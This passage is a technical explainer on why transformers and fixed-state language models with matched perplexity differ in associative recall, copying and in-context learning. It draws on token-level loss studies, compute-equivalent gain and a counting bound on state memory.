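# Language model architectures with equal perplexity but unequal recall, copying and in-context learning

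## What is being compared: loss, architectures, three skills and compute-equivalent gain

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained two kinds of 8-billion-parameter language model, a transformer and a recurrent "linear" model, on the same trillion tokens of web text. Their perplexities on a test set of Wikipedia articles were 9.19 and 9.20. When a prompt stated five people's birth years, scattered through about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and ended with a question about one of them, the transformer gave the right year more than 97% of the time and the recurrent model at most 68.2%.

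A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, given everything before it. Perplexity measures how good those probabilities are on average, and researchers commonly use it to decide whether a new architecture is as good as the transformer, which has dominated the field since soon after its publication in 2017. Several families of architectures that need less computation now equal or nearly equal the transformer's perplexity, but they can still do worse at tasks that depend on the exact content of the input. This discrepancy also matters for measuring progress in AI, because some estimates rest on the same measure. They express an improved method as a single number, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given average prediction error.

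### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, measured in nats. It is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The loss on a whole text is the average over all positions, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average.

Suppose a model gives the four actual tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, the average is 2.07, and the perplexity is about 8. Loosely, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) trained a 125-million-parameter transformer on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and it reached a loss of 2.40 nats and a perplexity of 11.01. A 0.01-nat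 difference in loss is about a 1% difference in perplexity, so the two models in the opening example differ by about 0.001 nats.

Loss is an average over tokens, so two models with equal loss can differ on particular kinds of token. For example, a text of 100 tokens might contain 98 ordinary tokens and 2 that repeat something said earlier. Model A has a loss of 2.40 nats on the ordinary tokens and 0.90 on the repeated ones, while model B has 2.38 and 1.88. Both average 2.37 nats, a perplexity of 10.7, but model A typically gives the repeated tokens a probability of about 41%, and model B about 15%. Model B's advantage of 0.02 nats on the ordinary tokens, too small to notice in the output, offsets its deficit of 0.98 nats on the repeated ones because the ordinary tokens are far more common.

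(A warning about units. A perplexity means something only relative to other perplexities on the same text, counted the same way. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, report a perplexity of 25.9 on Wikipedia articles for one of their models, counted per word. The same model's loss on held-out web text is 2.34 nats per token, which makes a perplexity of about 10.)

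### How a transformer uses earlier tokens

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer treats each position separately. The architectures differ in the sequence mixer, the component that moves information between positions.

In a transformer the sequence mixer is softmax attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three more: a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key serves as an address and the value as the content stored there. At position $t$ the layer compares the current query with every key so far and outputs a weighted average of the values:

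$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i$$

The exponential makes the selection sharp. If the query scores 10 against one key and 3 against another, the first value gets more than a thousand times the weight of the second. The keys and values of all earlier tokens stay in memory as separate entries in the key-value cache, which grows by one entry per layer with every token.

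### Fixed-state models

A fixed-state model keeps a constant-size block of numbers, called the state, rather than a growing list. The model updates the state at each token, and the state must contain whatever the model will need from the earlier text.

Linear attention is the simplest modern version, and one gets it from softmax attention by deleting the exponential and the normalization. The output is then $\sum_i (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$. Since the query no longer sits inside an exponential, it can move outside the sum, and the sum itself can accumulate one token at a time as a matrix $S$:

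$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

In linear attention, each token adds the product of its key and its value to a matrix, and a query reads the matrix out. If the matrix stores two pairs whose keys have length 1, querying with the first key returns $v_1 + (k_1^\top k_2)\, v_2$. If the keys are perpendicular, the second term is zero and the readout is exactly the first value. If their dot product is 0.3, the readout also includes 30% of the second value. A longer query vector can suppress this interference in softmax attention, because it widens the gap between the scores before the exponential is applied, but in linear attention it scales the signal and the interference equally.

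Later designs mostly try to manage the limited space better. A forget gate multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 before each write,

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top,$$

where the layer computes $\alpha_t$ from the current token. At a constant factor of 0.99, about 37% of an entry's strength is left after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000, so a model that has to hold on to distant facts must learn to keep the factor very close to 1. Gated linear attention uses a separate factor for each channel of the key.

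The delta rule corrects the memory and does not merely add to it. The layer first reads out what the state already holds under the current key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

When $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, the delta rule replaces the old value stored under that key with the new one, whereas plain linear attention would return their sum. Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate to the delta rule, and the recurrent model in the opening example is Allen-Zhu's variant of Gated DeltaNet.

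State-space models come from the study of linear dynamical systems in control engineering, but their updates are similar to those above. In Mamba-2, one of the best known, the update amounts to the forget-gate formula with a single decay factor per head (a head is one of several copies of the mechanism that run side by side in a layer). The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is the older recurrent design that transformers displaced. It carries vectors instead of a matrix and computes its gates from its own previous output through a nonlinear function, so training must go through a text token by token, whereas the linear updates above can be trained in parallel.

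A hybrid model combines attention layers with fixed-state layers, so it keeps a growing cache, but a smaller one than a transformer with attention in every layer. Some hybrids, such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next, alternate the two kinds of layer, while Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel.

Gated convolutions do not quite fit this scheme, but much of the early evidence on recall, including most of that from Arora and colleagues, concerns them. A convolution mixes earlier tokens using weights that depend only on how far back each token is, and after training those weights are the same for every input. Gating then multiplies the result, element by element, with a transformed copy of the input. RWKV is a gated convolution that also runs as an ordinary recurrence with a fixed state. Hyena, another gated convolution, has filters as long as the input, so it is not strictly a fixed-state model. Results about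 Hyena help show what attention does that mixers using less compute do not, but they are only indirect evidence about the effects of limited memory.

### Why anyone wants a fixed state

Fixed-state models are attractive because they do the same amount of work for every token and need the same memory at any length. To produce the next token, a transformer has to compare the new query with every stored key, so the attention work for the 100,000th token is a hundred times that for the 1,000th. In training, where every position attends to all those before it, the total attention work grows with the square of the length.

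In Lindqvist and Orvieto's 340-million-parameter models, each of the 20 layers has eight heads, each with a state of 128 by 128 numbers, or 131,072 numbers per layer. An ordinary transformer layer of the same width would store a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token, so its cache would outgrow the fixed state after 64 tokens and be 64 times as large at 4,096 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the caches of all 20 layers would hold about 4 billion numbers, compared with 2.6 million for the fixed states. Commercial transformers shrink their caches by sharing keys and values between heads, but this only slows the growth.

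In *Zoology (Blogpost 0)*, Arora, Zhang and Eyuboglu say they turned to these architectures because they wanted to process long sequences and large volumes of data. They asked whether giving up the transformer would change anything unexpected. Long inputs are the main reason for wanting a compressed memory, but they also put it under the most strain.

### Recall, copying and in-context learning

All three skills concern how a model uses its context, the text it is currently processing, rather than facts it learned in training. A model that completes "the capital of France is" relies on knowledge stored in its weights, and fixed-state models do well at such tasks. In Allen-Zhu's comparison, the best of them scored slightly above the transformers on an average of 13 tests of knowledge and common sense.

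Associative recall means producing the item that followed a given cue earlier in the same context. In an example from Lindqvist and Orvieto, a text states that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen. When "her notebook in the" appears later, a model with this skill continues with "kitchen". The cue can match the earlier wording exactly, as here, or rephrase it as a question ("Where did Maya leave her notebook?"), so that the model also has to connect the question to the statement. The birth-year test in the opening example is associative recall with five stored facts and one question.

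Recall takes more than storing tokens, because the model has to bind each item to the one before it. Many fixed-state layers do this with a short convolution, a small filter over the current token and the three before it. With the filter in place, the key written at one position can reflect the previous token while the value reflects the present one, so that "kitchen" goes into the state under an address derived from "in the". A transformer without such a filter can get the same effect from two attention layers. The first adds to each position a trace of the token before it, and the second searches for the position whose trace matches the current token. (In the opening example both models had extra short convolutions, which Allen-Zhu calls Canon layers, so a lack of them does not explain the difference.)

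Copying means reproducing a stretch of the input exactly. Given a string such as "7 K 2 2 Q 9" and a signal to begin, the model has to output the same string. It can do this by chaining recalls, using each token it produces as the cue for the next. This method breaks down when a token occurs twice with different successors, as "2" does here, followed once by "2" and once by "Q". The model then needs a longer cue or a record of its position. Copying also requires more memory than recall, because the model must retain every token of the source and the order of the tokens.

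Errors also accumulate. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, reproduces a 100-token string without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The same model can therefore look much better under teacher forcing, where the experimenter supplies the correct preceding tokens at each step and scores one token at a time, than when the experimenter scores whole copies.

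In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or other text in the input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a prompt might contain four film reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", and a fifth review without a label. If the model labels the fifth more accurately than it would have without the other four, it has learned in context.

In-context learning is the loosest of the three terms, and how much memory it requires depends on the task. If the prompt defines a dozen invented words and then uses one of them, learning from the prompt is hard to distinguish from associative recall. The film reviews are different, because the model can label the fifth review without being able to reproduce a word of the other four. For some tasks a small summary is provably enough, so a fixed-size state is no handicap. Fitting a straight line to a stream of points, for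 example, requires only five running totals (the number of points and the sums of *x*, *y*, *x*² and *xy*), however many points there are.

So there is no reason to expect the gap between architectures to be the same size for all three skills. Arora and colleagues cite earlier arguments that how well a model does associative recall predicts how well it learns in context, and their overview calls the two "highly correlated". That may well hold across the models people had studied, but it doesn't show that a model that fails at recall will fail at every kind of in-context learning.

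### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss between two training methods is hard to interpret, so people who study the pace of AI progress convert it into a difference in computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function *f*(*C*) such that the new method, trained with compute *C*/*f*(*C*), reaches the same performance as the old method trained with compute *C*. If *f*(*C*) = 3, the new method needs a third of the compute.

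An earlier habit was to quote a single multiplier, which is the value of *f* at one chosen budget. That is harmless when *f* is constant, and the usual shape of loss curves shows when it is. Suppose the loss of the old method falls with compute as $L = E + A\,C^{-a}$, where $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and that of the new method as $L = E + A'\,C^{-a'}$. Setting the old loss at $C$ equal to the new loss at $C/f$ and solving for $f$ gives

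$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/a'} C^{\,1 - a/a'}$$

When the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels out and one number describes the improvement at every scale; otherwise the gain changes with compute. If $a$ = 0.05 and $a'$ = 0.10, the gain grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. Gundlach and colleagues report that the gain from LSTMs to transformers also grows with compute and is about 77 at 2017 levels.

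If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, no amount of compute will close the gap, and the gain *f* is undefined.

The definition requires a fixed performance metric, which is usually loss but can be something else. Allen-Zhu measured the benefit of Canon layers in transformers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An 8-billion-parameter model with these layers reached the plain version's final score with about 28% fewer training tokens, a gain of roughly 1.4 if compute is proportional to tokens. A compute-equivalent gain measured by the score on one skill may be called a skill-specific gain. If two architectures have the same loss at the same compute, the gain measured by loss is 1 by definition, but the gain on recall could be 1, 5, or undefined if one architecture never reaches the other's recall score.

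### What "matched on perplexity" can mean

When someone writes that two architectures have the same perplexity, they may have held quite different things constant.

Most published comparisons fix model size and training data but not perplexity. Allen-Zhu's comparisons are unusually strict. Within each size, the models share the number of layers, the width, the tokens and their order, and the linear models also have equal state sizes. Even so, the linear models trained in smaller batches with more update steps. Each reported score is also the best over two or three learning rates, so the perplexity of 9.20 and the recall score beside it can come from different runs. Other comparisons are looser. In one size class of Arora and colleagues, the transformer has 125 million parameters, Hyena 158 million and RWKV 169 million. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models also differ in parameter count, because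 some update rules need extra projections.

A comparison at equal compute gives each architecture the same number of training FLOPs. Models of equal size trained on equal data can still use different amounts of compute. In that size class, processing a 2,048-token input takes 2.46 trillion operations in the transformer and 2.08 trillion in RWKV, even though RWKV has more parameters, and the difference widens with longer inputs because attention requires more compute. At equal compute, a fixed-state model could therefore train on more text or have more parameters. This is the natural comparison for someone choosing an architecture on a budget, but it covers only training compute, and much of the case for a fixed state rests on what it saves after training.

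Another option is to compare architectures at equal loss, training each until it reaches the same value, regardless of the compute, data or model size required. Compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the compute two architectures need to reach the same loss. Matching loss is also the cleanest way to test whether loss determines a skill, because any remaining difference in recall can't come from one model being the better predictor on average. When only size and data are fixed, better average prediction may explain the difference. In the size class just mentioned, the transformer recalls better than Hyena, but it also has lower perplexity, 11.01 against 11.60. The opening pair is informative because it comes close to meeting both conditions, since the models were chosen to match in size and data and also reached the same perplexity.

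## Where in a text the architectures' losses differ

Researchers can group the tokens of a test text and average the loss within each group rather than over the whole text, which takes almost no extra computation. The earliest comparisons between recurrent models and transformers grouped tokens by their position in the text. Later comparisons grouped them by kind, particularly by whether the correct token had already appeared in the context.

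### Early tokens and late tokens

In principle, an LSTM can carry information forward over any distance. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how far back trained LSTMs actually used their context by removing or scrambling part of it at test time. If the loss didn't change, the model had not been using that part. The models were trained on two small datasets that were standard at the time, Penn Treebank (0.9 million words of the Wall Street Journal) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million words of Wikipedia), and reached perplexities of about 59 and 67 respectively.

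The first experiment cut the context down to the last *n* words. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value at about 150 words on Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. Changing the model's size or training settings changed the perplexity but not how it levelled off. However, the amount of useful context depended on the word being predicted. The model needed only the last 10 words to predict determiners such as "the" and the last 50 to predict common words, but more than 200 to predict infrequent words (fewer than 800 occurrences in the training text).

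Khandelwal and colleagues also tested word order. Scrambling a stretch of 20 words raised the loss substantially only when it was the most recent stretch. Shuffling or reversing everything before the last 50 words had no effect on the loss, but replacing those distant words with random text raised it. So the LSTM still used which words had occurred further back, but not their order. That is enough to keep track of a topic, but not for associative recall, which depends on which word followed which.

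A third experiment concerned words that had already appeared in the context. For words whose only earlier occurrences lay more than 50 words back, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. The LSTM mostly predicted these words from the general subject rather than copying them. For words with a recent occurrence, deleting the word itself raised perplexity more (almost 9%) than deleting the distant text did (about 3.5%).

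Khandelwal and colleagues then gave the LSTM a neural cache, a separate store that keeps the model's internal vector at each past position together with the word that belonged there. The cache compares the current vector with every stored one, passes the scores through an exponential, and raises the probability of words whose vectors match. This is close to adding softmax attention with a growing memory to a recurrent model. Without the cache, perplexity on words that had appeared only in the distant context was 28% higher on Penn Treebank and 53% higher on WikiText-2, compared with 22% and 32% higher for words that had appeared nearby. However, the cache worsened predictions of words that had not occurred before, which made up 36% of one collection and 20% of the other.

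The models were not trained on damaged text, so some of each increase in loss may come from the unfamiliar input, and the measured losses are upper bounds. This makes the null results more trustworthy than the increases, especially the finding that shuffling distant words had no effect. Still, the models were small and trained on very little text, and there was no transformer for comparison.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared the losses of LSTMs and transformers at different positions in the context. They trained both on the same collection of about 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a context of 1,024 tokens. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning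 of the context but did worse on later ones.

An LSTM's state can hold what matters about the nine tokens before position 10, but it has to compress the 999 before position 1,000, which a transformer keeps in full. If Kaplan's LSTMs behaved like Khandelwal's, most of the context more than a few hundred tokens back was nearly useless to them. Larger transformers, by contrast, improved faster as the context grew.

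It follows that the average gap between the two architectures depends on the length of the texts. If $g(t)$ is the difference in loss at position $t$, the average difference over a context of $T$ tokens is

$$\bar g(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(t)$$

Suppose two models with different architectures have equal loss over the first 100 tokens of a text and differ by 0.2 nats at every later position. Their average gap is then zero on texts of 100 tokens, 0.10 nats on texts of 200 tokens, and 0.18 nats on texts of 1,000 tokens.

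The choice of context length matters more when losses are converted into compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$ when training compute $C$ is well allocated, so a 1% reduction in loss takes about 22% more compute. If the transformer's loss is 3 nats in both cases, a gap of 0.10 nats corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9, and a gap of 0.18 nats to about 3.2. A gain measured this way therefore holds for a particular context length, even when nobody states that length.

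Sorting tokens by position is crude, though, because the thousandth token of an article might be "the", which any model can predict from the last few words, or a surname that appeared once on the first page.

### Rare word pairs that repeat

*Zoology* sorted predictions by the second criterion, whether the context already contained the answer. Arora and colleagues trained 17 models on the Pile, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter models saw 50 billion tokens and the smaller ones 10 billion. The five architectures were the transformer, three gated convolutions (H3, Hyena and RWKV) and a long convolution without gating. The best gated convolution had a perplexity 2.14 points higher than the transformer's at 70 million parameters, 0.59 higher in the next size class and 0.35 higher at about 360 million.

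To see where this gap lay, they needed to find the tokens in ordinary text that require recall, which nobody had labelled. They counted a token as an AR-hit if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already appeared in the same context and that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, give the example of "Maison Bergey", where "Bergey" is an AR-hit the second time the pair appears. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "Barack Obama", which a model can complete from what it learned in training, without using the context. AR-hits make up 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile.

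At around 360 million parameters the losses, in nats, were as follows.

| Architecture | All tokens | AR-hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| H3 | 2.34 | 1.57 | 2.40 |
| Long convolution, no gating | 2.57 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

RWKV's loss is only 0.03 or 0.04 nats higher than the transformer's overall, and it is marginally lower on the 93.6% of tokens that are not AR-hits. On the AR-hits, RWKV's loss is 0.66 nats higher. The transformer typically gives the right token there a probability of about 51%, and RWKV gives it about 26%.

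Arora and colleagues summarized such comparisons as the share of the overall gap that comes from AR-hits:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{AR}} \times n_{\text{AR}}}{\Delta L \times n}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\text{AR}}$ and $\Delta L$ are the differences in loss on AR-hits and on all tokens, and $n_{\text{AR}}$ and $n$ are the corresponding numbers of tokens. For the RWKV model above, AR-hits contribute 0.66 × 0.064 = 0.042 nats, which is more than the whole gap, because RWKV has a slightly lower loss than the comparison model on the other tokens. The published share is 100%. Averaged over the models, AR-hits account for 82% of the gap.

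That average covers a wide range of shares, including about 40% for the long convolution, which is worse at everything, and 66% to 88% for H3. At least one of the published shares looks wrong. The table lists 98.2% for the 358-million-parameter Hyena, but applying the formula to its printed losses gives about 65%. The main result does not depend on that entry, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 82%. The word "explained", which often accompanies the figure, means only that 82% of the gap would disappear if the other models matched the transformer on AR-hits and changed nowhere else, and does not refer to a cause.

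Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that the gap on AR-hits was largest for the pairs that were rarest in training and virtually absent for common ones. This suggests that the gap reflects recall, since it should not depend on a pair's frequency in training if AR-hits were difficult for some unrelated reason.

A transformer with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity on AR-hits than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (2.41 against 3.43). The Hyena model had 20 times as many parameters and trained on five times as many tokens, so it used roughly 100 times the training compute, assuming compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Attention's skill-specific gain over Hyena on AR-hits was therefore more than 100 at this scale, which one would not infer from the gap in overall loss between models of the same size.

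This factor does not carry over to modern fixed-state models, because Hyena is not strictly a fixed-state model. RWKV is more similar to those models. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a released 7-billion-parameter RWKV model got worse on artificial sequences of random token pairs as the number of pairs rose from 16 to 256, while Llama 2, a transformer of the same size, did not. The two models had different training data, so this is weaker evidence about architecture than the 17 matched runs.

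### Newer models: better on average, worse at recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis with newer fixed-state designs. They trained 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with a context of 4,096 tokens, and measured the loss on about 16 million held-out tokens. The models included a softmax transformer; DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without a forget gate; and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which adds a separate forgetting factor for each channel of the key. The table gives the losses of DeltaNet and KDA relative to the transformer's, so a positive number means a worse prediction.

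| Tokens | Count | DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not AR-hits | 15,712,918 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| AR-hits | 273,070 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| AR-hits, 1–511 tokens back | 226,922 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| AR-hits, 512 or more tokens back | 46,148 | +0.46 | +0.33 |

Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet show the same pattern. Gated linear attention has a deficit of 0.22 nats on AR-hits and 0.02 on the rest, and Gated DeltaNet has deficits of 0.14 and 0.01. The 17% of AR-hits that lie 512 or more tokens back contribute about half of KDA's total deficit on AR-hits.

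KDA is the clearest case of a model whose average conceals its weakness. AR-hits make up 1.7% of the tokens here, so its average difference from the transformer is

$$0.983 \times (-0.02) + 0.017 \times 0.12 \approx -0.018 \text{ nats}$$

KDA has a lower average loss but is worse at recall. The inputs to this sum are rounded to two decimals, but the unrounded values would still give a negative result, somewhere between about −0.023 and −0.013.

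KDA might not come out ahead again in a second training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss of their own models varied by roughly 0.02 nats with the random seed used to start training, which is about as large as KDA's advantage. KDA also needs some extra parameters for its forgetting factors. It is safer to say that the two models have about the same average loss. KDA's deficit of 0.33 nats on distant AR-hits is far larger than the variation between seeds.

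The deficit's effect on the average loss depends on the text. If the differences on each kind of token stayed the same, KDA would lose its overall advantage once AR-hits made up more than about 14% of the tokens. The share in ordinary web text is far lower, but a document that keeps repeating the same unusual names might come close.

The 1.7% share is much lower than *Zoology*'s 6.4%, even though both teams used practically the same rule. Lindqvist and Orvieto traced most of the difference to the text and the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. With the same tokenizer, they counted 1.7% in FineWeb-Edu and 3.8% in a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, because pairs of tokens repeat much more often in the Pile. Switching to the GPT-2 tokenizer, which *Zoology* used, raised the two figures to 2.4% and 4.3%. The rest of the difference may come from the missing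 parts of the Pile, about a quarter of the original, and from how each team estimated a pair's frequency.

The share of the gap that comes from AR-hits changes even more. By *Zoology*'s formula, it is about 7% for DeltaNet, 16% for gated linear attention and 20% for Gated DeltaNet, though the last figure is very rough because it involves dividing by a rounded 0.01. The formula can't be applied to KDA, which has no overall gap to divide up. So the 82% figure doesn't hold for models without attention in general. It was measured on an older family of architectures, with deficits of 0.65 nats or more on AR-hits, and on a collection of text with many AR-hits.

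The fixed-state models' disadvantage on repeated rare tokens also depends largely on whether the preceding token repeats. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared rare tokens that occur at least twice in a context according to whether the token just before them was the same both times. If a text mentions "Captain Bergey" and "Captain" comes before the name again later, the model has an exact cue. If the text has "old Bergey" instead, the only clue is that the name has appeared before. When the first mention was 512 or more tokens back, the fixed-state models trailed the transformer by 0.52 to 0.85 nats with the exact cue and by only 0.02 to 0.20 nats without it. At shorter distances and without the exact cue, KDA was 0.11 nats better than the transformer.

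Fixed-state models are about as good as the transformer at predicting that an unusual word may come up again, so a general weakness on rare words doesn't explain the difference. They do worse when the next word is the one that followed a particular cue much earlier in the text. Khandelwal's LSTMs had a cruder version of the same weakness, as they kept track of which words had occurred but lost their order.

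### Copied phrases and content words

The architectures compared so far differed at least slightly in average loss. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) includes a more closely matched pair. It uses checkpoints from three 1-billion-parameter training runs with matched data and budgets: a transformer, a recurrent model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Averaged over all tokens, the losses of the transformer and the recurrent model looked roughly equal, especially late in training.

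The models' losses differed on two subsets of tokens. The first contained only tokens that completed a five-token sequence already present in the context. On these the recurrent model was consistently 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than both the transformer and the hybrid, so the models with attention typically gave the right token a probability 11% to 22% higher. The second subset excluded every token that completed a repeated sequence of up to four tokens and kept ten classes of mostly content words, such as nouns and verbs. Here the hybrid did best, followed by the recurrent model and then the transformer. The recurrent model's advantage over the transformer on such words offset its disadvantage on repeated sequences, so the two had nearly equal losses over all tokens.

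Li and Merrill picked those ten classes because a larger hybrid had done especially well on them, so the small hybrid's lead on them was to be expected. The purely recurrent model's lead is more informative because that model has no attention layers.

Unlike an AR-hit, a repeated five-token sequence has a cue of four tokens instead of one and no frequency limit, so stock phrases count along with quotations and names. It is the closest thing to a copying test in ordinary text, but it is lenient because the scoring amounts to teacher forcing. None of these filters measures in-context learning in the sense of learning a task from examples. The fall in loss from early to late positions comes closest, but it also reflects everything else that a longer context provides.

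The larger comparison used Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, both released by the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion parameters. They share a tokenizer and have closely matched training data and methods. Li and Merrill ran both models on the same 8,192-token passages of prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX, took the difference in loss at every token, and averaged it by word class and by the token's role in the text.

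The hybrid had the lower loss on most kinds of token, but by varying amounts. In prose, its advantage was 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words such as "of" and "because". The advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in every domain. On repeated sequences, it shrank quickly with length and was close to zero for long ones, up to the maximum of 16 tokens. The hybrid gained least on tokens that the visible text determined, such as a closing bracket, which has to match one already open, or a token in a long repeated passage, which can be copied.

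Content words also differ from function words in other ways, such as being rarer and harder to predict. Li and Merrill therefore fitted a regression that predicted the difference in loss from a token's word class, frequency, difficulty, position and distance from its last occurrence, and from whether it completed a repeated sequence. The contrast between content and function words remained with these controls, and repetition still shifted the difference in the transformer's favor.

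Another test used artificial passages with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a piece of information and the point where the model needed it. One kind introduced a man and a woman with different roles and later required "he" or "she" for one of the roles. Another gave two people different attributes and later required the model to identify who had one of them. The hybrid did better on both. A third kind opened a bracket or an HTML tag and later closed it, and the transformer had the lower loss on the closing token at every distance. So distance alone doesn't determine which architecture does better.

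Li and Merrill interpret the first two kinds as tests of tracking a changing situation, at which recurrent layers have a theoretical advantage. This interpretation is questionable for the second kind, because finding the person who goes with a given attribute looks very much like associative recall, which the transformer should be good at. Yet the transformer scored below chance at intermediate distances. With only two names to choose from, that suggests a bias toward the wrong one and not just a failure to remember. The hybrid also has attention layers, so its success does not show that the recurrent layers were responsible for it.

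The same caution applies to the whole 7-billion-parameter comparison, which shows where adding recurrent layers helps but gives little evidence of how much worse a model does without attention. Olmo Hybrid can still look up earlier tokens, which is presumably why it doesn't fall behind on repeated passages. The evidence that lacking attention hurts comes from the 1-billion-parameter recurrent model.

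Li and Merrill also offer a partial explanation for the small differences on function words. If the grammar of a sentence limits the next token to one of $k$ candidates, a predictor that uses only this constraint can give each candidate equal probability, and its loss is then at most $\ln k$ nats. Other information from the context can therefore reduce the loss by at most $\ln k$ nats, which is 0.69 for two candidates and 9.2 for 10,000 nouns. The argument is correct and the measured differences fall within this limit, but they are too far below it for the limit to explain them. For a class of 20 prepositions the limit is 3 nats, more than 100 times the 0.024 nats observed on function words.

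### Why sorted losses do not reveal causes

In all of the comparisons between architectures above, the researchers sorted the predictions of finished models, which can locate a difference precisely without identifying its cause. For example, KDA's deficit of 0.33 nats on distant AR-hits could arise because its state is too small to hold everything in a 4,096-token context. It could also arise if the state is large enough but its forgetting factors are set too low, so that early entries fade before they are needed. Either problem would produce a deficit that grows with distance. Or the model may never have learned to store word pairs in a retrievable form, because only 1.7% of the training tokens rewarded it for doing so. All three explanations are consistent with the same table. Lindqvist and Orvieto emphasize the training explanation, but their main evidence is that retraining narrows the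 gap with the state size unchanged, which the sorted losses alone could not have shown.

The groups also measure skills only indirectly. A model may predict an AR-hit well without recall because the sentence already makes the word likely, and it may use recall on tokens the rule leaves out, such as those in a paraphrase of an earlier statement. Li and Merrill acknowledge the same problem with their word classes. A noun can nearly repeat earlier text in one sentence and require a new inference in another, and the regression reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. They describe their sorting of natural text as correlational and do not trace the hybrid's advantage to particular layers.

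Khandelwal's method goes further by changing the context and measuring the effect on the prediction. Here, that would mean deleting the first "Maison Bergey" and measuring how much the loss rises on the second. A large rise in the transformer and a small one in the recurrent model would show that only the transformer made much use of the earlier mention. It would not show whether the recurrent model had lost the name or kept it in a form it could not retrieve.

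## What a fixed-size memory can and cannot do in theory

A recurrent model may fail to recall a name from earlier in a text because its fixed-size state had no room for it. The limit on how much the state can hold depends only on its number of bits, so one can calculate it without training a model.

### The counting bound

Suppose a model with a 10-bit state has to copy a string of 12 binary digits. The state can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, but there are 2¹² = 4,096 such strings, so many of them must lead to the same state as another string. After the signal to begin copying, the model's output depends only on that state. The model feeds each output token back in as its next input, but the token adds no information because the model computed it from the state. Two strings that lead to the same state therefore get the same output, which is right for at most one of them, so the model can copy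 at most 1,024 of the 4,096 strings correctly.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general version. For a state of $b$ bits and random strings of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of size $D$,

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

Storing a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$ takes $L \log_2 D$ bits, and every bit the state lacks halves the chance of copying the string correctly. If a token takes 17 bits, a model whose state is one token too small copies at most one string in 131,072 without a mistake.

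The bound applies to LSTMs, Mamba and the delta rule, because the proof holds however the model updates its state. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because parameters are the same for every input and so can't record which input the model has just read.

Recall has a similar limit. If a text states $n$ pairs with random values and the question comes at the end, the state has to hold all $n$ values, because the model cannot know which one it will need. (If the question comes first, the model can hold on to the question and ignore everything that doesn't match it, which takes very little memory.) Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, derived a version that allows for errors. A model that answers correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$, with values from a vocabulary of size $V$, can handle at most

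$$n \le \frac{b}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

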